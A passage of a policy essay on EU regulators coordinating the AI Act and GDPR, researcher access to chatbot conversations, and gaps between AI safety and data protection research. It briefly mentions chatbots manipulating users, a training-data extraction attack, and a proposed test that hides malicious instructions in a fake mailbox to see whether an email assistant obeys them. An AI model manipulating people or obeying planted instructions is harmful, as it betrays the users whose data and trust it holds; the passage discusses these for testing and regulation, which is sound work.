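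MLex's *EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay* reported that the Commission and data regulators agreed to "closely cooperate" on the guidelines only after tensions between them. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected the guidelines early in 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). There was still no draft by March 2026, when an EU official said that one would follow in the coming months and that the drafters would not wait for legislators to finish amending the two laws (Bertuzzi (2026), *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June the draft was still expected soon. No draft appears to have been published by early December 2026, so a final version this year is now very unlikely.

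Changes to the law may explain part of the delay. Guidance on bias detection, for instance, is hard to write while legislators are deciding who may use sensitive data for it. But the AI Act's amendments have been law since July, and only the GDPR's are still under negotiation.

Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB lawyer, said at a conference covered by IAPP that the planned guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let an organisation combine its DPIA and its fundamental rights impact assessment in one document, so the town council from the earlier example would have much less information to copy between them. Pažereckaitė also said that information prepared for the AI Act can help a company show that it complies with the GDPR. Stephan Geering, a compliance officer at the education company Blackboard, cautioned that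 transparency under the GDPR enables people to exercise their rights, while in AI it can help to build trust in the technology. A rejected applicant may therefore find nothing useful in a user manual that satisfies the AI Act.

The topics IAPP listed did not include how authorities should divide a case. If the guidelines leave this out, they will help companies more than regulators.

### Two models for joint guidance

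In explaining how the GDPR fits with other EU laws, the EDPB wrote its DSA guidelines by itself but worked with the Commission on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits what the largest platforms may do to competitors and users.

The DSA guidelines took about a year from the consultation draft to the final version in September 2026. The EDPB received 33 responses, four of them from public authorities, which asked for legal certainty, no conflicting enforcement and practical cooperation. The EDPB could decide on the text alone, but it cannot commit the Commission or the national authorities that enforce the DSA.

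The DMA guidelines commit both the EDPB and the Commission. *DMA and GDPR*, the copy of the EDPB's announcement published by AZOP, the Croatian DPA, reports that the two prepare the final text together and both adopt it. This gives companies more certainty, because the Commission enforces the DMA. But they have to agree on every sentence. They published their draft in October 2025, and in December 2026 the EDPB's website still linked to that version.

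For the AI Act, joint guidelines are worth the extra time because the AI Office, as part of the Commission, would have to follow them in practice. But they would not bind the national market surveillance authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems and would not help write the guidelines.

Cooperation on a single case can be much faster. On 16 April 2026, the Commission asked the EDPB to comment on measures that would make Google's parent company share search data with rival search engines. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, sent detailed comments 19 days later. She welcomed the Commission's efforts but warned that the same measures might not make data anonymous in other cases. The Commission had already published its proposal, so the EDPB could comment without seeing confidential information. An investigation into an unreleased AI model would require access to such information.

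### What stands in the way

**Regulators lack a clear legal basis for sharing information.** In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) called on the Commission to propose a law that would let regulators in neighbouring fields exchange information, including confidential information. It warned that increasingly complex complaints, some of them about AI, were making the problem more urgent (Figueiredo, *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says*, 2026). The EDPB wrote to the Commission about it again on 12 November. The wider revision of EU data protection rules, on which the Council agreed its position in October, would be a suitable place for such a provision (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

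Article 77 of the AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation on the high-risk systems listed in the Act, but not to information the AI Office holds on general-purpose models. If the Office's tests showed that a model reveals people's telephone numbers, the Irish data protection authority would have no clear right to see the results.

**Confidentiality and security.** DPA staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and the AI Act protects trade secrets and source code. The EDPB's July draft would require authorities to put a security classification on information they exchange and to ask permission before using confidential information in their own proceedings. The draft warns that asking permission may conflict with an authority's duty to act on what it has learned. A classification does not ensure that the recipient has secure computers or staff with clearance.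 The AI Office has good reason to be careful with the report of a successful test attack on a hospital network, for example, because it would help criminals as well as regulators.

Data protection and AI authorities work to different timetables. DPAs can already act against a recruitment system, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to it until December 2027. A DPA must tell a complainant about progress within three months. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under the Office's exclusive supervision, the Office has four months just to say whether it will. A lead DPA in a cross-border case will normally have 12 to 15 months to propose a decision. An AI regulator that waited for this decision might rule on software that is no longer in use, but if it went ahead, it might contradict the DPA or put whichever fine came second at risk.

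The DPAs did not reject the Commission's proposal to give the AI Office more supervision, but they wanted limits. In IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), the Maltese DPA's summary of their opinion, Talus insists that DPAs "must maintain a central role" where personal data are concerned. Wiewiórowski wanted the Office's role clearly defined, and no interference with his independent supervision of the EU institutions' own AI. The legislators met his second demand by leaving those systems under his supervision in the final Omnibus. Talus's demand is harder to put into practice. Nearly every AI system handles some personal data, so a "central role" could mean anything from a short consultation to a say in most of the AI Office's cases.

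### A single authority, a forum or a sharing clause

Merging the authorities would be the most thorough remedy. An applicant would have one office to complain to, and the engineers who test a model would work with the lawyers who assess its training data. The EDPS already supervises both data protection and AI in the EU institutions. But the EU Charter requires an independent authority for data protection, so DPAs could not simply join the AI Office inside the Commission. Legislators would have to create a new agency or move the AI Office's powers out of the Commission, and either would take years. A merged authority would also inherit the DPAs' heavy load of complaints.

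Putting enforcement in a single institution might not solve the problem of sharing information. The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act against the largest platforms, but the Omnibus recitals allow it to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Two departments of one institution can therefore face the same barrier as two separate authorities.

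A standing forum is quicker to set up. In 2020 the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. It has a small staff, and its members plan projects and publish work together. For a year from 2024 it also ran a service that gave companies one informal answer to questions involving several regulators. The Spanish software company could use such a service before launch, when a correction costs little. At EU level, the EDPS has proposed a similar forum called Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, according to a notice republished by Europrivacy. The EDPB also takes part in several specialised groups, such as one on protecting minors under the DSA (EDPB's *Cross-regulatory cooperation*).

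The British forum cannot decide a case or overrule a member, and UK statutes determine which confidential information its members may exchange. A similar European forum would help authorities notice when they are investigating the same company, but an official with crucial test results might still not be allowed to share them. Meetings also take time, and the AI Office is too small to send someone to every group.

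A sharing clause would remove that obstacle. EU law already has a comparable clause for financial crime, which lets banks and other companies share information with each other and with public authorities within clear limits. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on it with the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority. A clear duty to coordinate would also make it easier to defend two fines against the objection that they punish a company twice.

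Companies can reasonably object to authorities sharing their information. A developer that expects its safety report to become evidence in a GDPR case may test less or write less down, and the AI Office depends heavily on such reports. The developer may also lose the chance to defend itself if one authority passes documents to another that had no power to seize them. Under an optional safeguard in the EDPB's draft, the authority tells the company before sharing information and, if necessary, asks for its authorisation. Giving companies a right to refuse would go too far, because those with the most to hide would use it.

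Competition law has a better compromise. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's investigation as evidence, but could rely on it to decide whether to open their own case. Under a similar rule, the AI Office could tell the Irish DPA that a model had revealed private telephone numbers, without handing over the instructions that made it do so. The DPA would then have to order a new test or run one itself before it could fine the developer. This would take longer than forwarding the file, but the developer would know how the DPA had obtained its evidence and could challenge it in court.

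## Research across the two fields

Legislators can require two authorities to share a file, but researchers mostly choose whom they work with. Researchers who study manipulation by chatbots need to know what the law allows them to do with real conversations, and lawyers need an engineer's help to find out whether a model still contains someone's telephone number.

### How separate are the two communities?

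The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) concludes that people working on AI policy and privacy policy tend to tackle the same problems with little cooperation. It describes many in AI policy as driven by innovation, and those in privacy policy as more cautious after decades of applying data protection law. This is the judgement of well-placed observers, who did not measure the gap. The report's "AI community" also includes many developers with no particular interest in safety.

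Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and fewer than 10% both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

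The method produces part of this result. It assigns authors to a field by the terms in their papers, and co-authors share the terms of their joint papers, so they tend to end up in the same field. By the same count, 51% of these authors had used terms from both fields. Another of the study's measures shows a smaller gap. A chain of at most five co-authorships links 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, and would link 21.5% if the field labels were random.

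Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration comes from how these researchers collaborate in general.

AI ethics is only a rough stand-in for data protection. Both deal with discrimination and automated decisions, but many data protection scholars are lawyers who publish in law journals, and the study covered only computing conferences. These lawyers are probably less connected to safety researchers than AI ethics researchers are, since they have fewer occasions to meet them.

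### Words that mislead

The EDPB called for "alignment" between the GDPR and other digital laws, meaning that the rules should be consistent. In machine learning, alignment means getting a model to pursue what people intend. Within that field, Roytburg and Miller find that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values the model should follow.

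The word "safety" causes similar trouble. Under the AI Act, a safety component is a part of a product whose failure can endanger people or property, such as a lift's brake control. In a machine learning paper, "safety training" often means teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. A model that always refuses to explain how to make explosives may still be unsafe for controlling a lift.

According to the OECD, AI experts often use "privacy" to refer to the personal information in training data and the risk that a model will leak it. For data protection lawyers, the word also covers people's right to know what happens to their data and to object. If a company uses differential privacy to train a model on letters it had no right to read, an engineer and a lawyer could both be correct when the engineer calls the model private and the lawyer calls the training unlawful.

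Engineers and privacy lawyers also mean different things by "fairness". Engineers usually compare a system's results for different groups of people. Privacy lawyers ask whether an organisation handles people's data openly and in ways they would reasonably expect. An assistant that ranks men's and women's job applications equally well may still be unfair to all the applicants in the lawyers' sense if nobody told them it was being used. French has a separate word for each idea, *équité* for the engineers' meaning and *loyauté* for the lawyers'.

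### A million conversations

Suppose a university team in the EU wants to study how chatbots manipulate people, and asks an AI company for a million real conversations. The team first has to explain why it needs so many. Severe cases were rare in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so a small sample would contain too few to compare topics or groups of users. If one conversation in 2,000 contains serious manipulation, a million would contain about 500 cases, but 10,000 would contain only about five.

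Instead of reading all million conversations, the researchers could have a program on the company's servers search them and pass on only the suspicious ones, with names removed. If the program catches 90% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it selects about 5,450, including 450 real cases. To look for cases it missed, the researchers could read 5,000 of the rest. If they find none, they can conclude from the rule of thumb for clean tests only that the rate among the rest is probably below 3 in 5,000, so the program could still have missed almost 600 cases. Reading fewer conversations protects users' privacy but leaves the researchers less certain of their results.

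Both organisations need a legal basis, the company for handing over the conversations and the university for studying them. Users wrote their messages to get answers, but the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from April, the company can therefore skip the usual compatibility test and can often rely on its existing legal basis. The university can rely on either of two bases that don't require consent: a public task, if legislation covers its research, or legitimate interest, where genuine research often carries significant weight.

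These advantages apply only to research that is "genuinely scientific". The EDPB lists six factors for judging this. A project that meets all six can be presumed to qualify; otherwise, the team has to justify why it should. Commercial research can qualify too. The AI Act's research exemption does not change the team's obligations under the GDPR.

Sensitive data are the hardest legal problem, because the team needs an exception under Article 9 to study them. It could obtain users' explicit consent or rely on a law that permits such research. These laws differ between countries. Germany's data protection act, for example, allows research without consent if the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Removing all sensitive conversations would make the legal problem simpler but damage the study, since severe cases were more common in personal conversations.

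The company must also tell its users about the new purpose before it passes on their conversations, which it can do easily by email. The university has a separate duty to inform people, unless doing so is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The last exception is weak for old conversations, because a notice sent today cannot change what someone wrote last year. Neither organisation can easily reach a friend whose illness a user described, so a public notice may have to be enough for such people.

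People can still ask for their data to be deleted. Researchers may refuse only if deletion would make the study impossible or seriously impair it, and deleting one conversation out of a million is very unlikely to do that.

If a co-author at an American university wants to read the conversations, even remotely, the rules on transfers outside the EU apply. The EU's data agreement with the United States covers only organisations that have joined it, and most American universities cannot join. The team would need contractual safeguards and have to assess American surveillance law, unless the co-author left the reading to colleagues in Europe. Sharing the conversations with a co-author in Britain is simpler, because the Commission recognises British data protection as adequate.

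None of this requires the company to share anything. The Digital Services Act may, because it lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, which include ChatGPT, to study systemic risks. But legislators adopted the Act weeks before ChatGPT's release, and it is uncertain whether this right covers private conversations.

The team could also get conversations from users instead of the company. Volunteers can use their right of access to download their conversations and donate them. Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and collected a million of them. Both methods avoid company secrecy, but people may confide less in a chatbot if they know that researchers will read their messages. Volunteers also cannot consent on behalf of other people they mention, such as a friend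 whose illness they describe.

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses to share conversations | Company policy | A request under the Digital Services Act, or volunteers |
| Users wrote their messages for another purpose | Mostly caution | The GDPR's presumption in favour of research |
| Conversations reveal illnesses or beliefs | Law | Explicit consent or a suitable national law |
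| Users do not know about the study | Law | An email from the company |
| An American co-author wants access | Law | Contractual safeguards, or reading done in Europe |
| An ethics committee demands everyone's consent for ordinary data | Usually caution | Clear final guidelines from the EDPB |
| The company wants to approve the article | Contract | A university rule against such clauses |

Companies sometimes present their own choice as a legal obligation. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. The company cited a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission responded that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

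### Would the reform of the GDPR help?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) quotes the definition, which includes "technological development and demonstration" and allows research that also serves a commercial interest. Under the definition, research must aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing and must follow ethical standards. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* reports that further use of data for research would also automatically count as compatible with the original purpose. For the university team, this would mostly confirm what is already in the EDPB's draft.

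The definition of scientific research matters more to AI companies. Some members of the European Parliament want it to state that developing and testing AI can qualify, while others want to exclude AI development. The two members leading the negotiations also disagree, according to Wyber. Aura Salla follows the OECD's broad concept of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit the definition to autonomous work in the public interest. Kaljurand's version would probably cover the university but might exclude a company's safety team, because managers can stop its studies. A broad definition could let a company classify ordinary product development as research.

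Science Europe, which represents research funders and research organisations, proposes a better criterion in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*. It wants to define research by its nature and methods instead of its expected use, and to include studies that check earlier results. A safety team that follows a protocol and publishes its findings could then qualify, while a product team that only wants more users to click would not.

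The data protection authorities have welcomed a common definition, as Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains. But EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council text appeared to have dropped it. By November, Science Europe was commenting on progress towards a definition in the Council's final negotiating position.

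The research rules have not changed so far. EU leaders wanted agreement on all such reforms before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but negotiations with Parliament had not begun by late November. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council also wants to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. If that becomes law, a company may be able to train a model on conversations about illness more easily than outsiders can study how the model treats people who are ill.

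### Careers, secrecy and access

Working across the two fields is a career risk for young researchers. A paper at a leading conference can make a computer scientist's career, but a law faculty may give it little credit and expect long journal articles instead. Much AI safety research depends on money from a few philanthropic donors and AI companies, whereas legal scholars rely more on universities and public research councils. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and review panels with members from both fields. These would help only if the people who decide on jobs and grants also value the resulting papers.

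AI safety researchers sometimes withhold findings because a criminal could use them. Data protection authorities are under more pressure to publish, because they must issue annual reports and give reasons for their decisions, and in many countries journalists can request their documents. Computer security researchers have a workable compromise. They tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about their repeated-word attack and waited 90 days before publishing it.

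Waiting to publish does not help if nobody can fix the problem, for example because the model is already on thousands of private computers. In that case, researchers and DPAs could publish how often a model reveals telephone numbers but withhold the exact prompts. This would warn people of the danger without showing them how to carry out the attack. But other researchers could not easily check the result, so someone independent should have access to the full method.

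For the most sensitive work, even trusted colleagues may need security clearance. In the UK, the level that gives regular access to secret material normally requires five years' residence, so a Spanish privacy expert who moved to London last year would probably have to wait. A project can reduce this problem by separating tasks, since someone who examines whether a model leaks addresses does not need to see tests involving biological weapons.

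Researchers in both fields depend on companies. Longpre and colleagues (2024) warned that AI companies' terms of use discourage independent testing, because researchers who probe a model's safeguards risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They called on companies to protect good-faith research. This protection would help people who test public models, but it would not give the university team its million conversations.

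### What joint work has produced

The OECD set up an expert group on AI, data and privacy in early 2024, with members from DPAs, governments, companies, civil society and universities. It planned to compare the two fields' principles, work towards common definitions and explore technologies that protect privacy. The OECD's 2024 report, to which the group contributed, compares the principles and explains several differences in vocabulary. It identifies discrimination as a good subject for cooperation, because AI experts have studied many sources of bias and DPAs have judged actual cases. But it calls its comparison preliminary and does not offer a common test or data set.

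In February 2025, the DPAs of the UK, France, Australia, South Korea and Ireland issued a joint statement that is mostly a list of intentions. According to Slaughter and May's *DP regulators focus on AI innovation and collaboration*, they promised to develop a shared understanding of the legal grounds for AI training and of proportionate safety measures, to monitor AI's effects and to work more closely with other regulators. All the signatories are DPAs, so the statement does not bring the two fields together. Slaughter and May suspect that DPAs also want to become their countries' lead AI regulators and to avoid looking like obstacles to AI.

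PANAME's partners, who come from data protection, cybersecurity and computer science, have gone further and released software that others can use. A similar project could build on Roytburg and Miller's proposal for shared tests, which would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. To test an email assistant, engineers could create a fake mailbox and hide malicious instructions in it, while lawyers decide which emails the assistant needs for each task. The test would measure how often the assistant obeys the hidden instructions and how often it opens emails it does not need. It would also have to measure how many tasks the assistant completes, because an assistant that never opened an email would otherwise get a perfect score.
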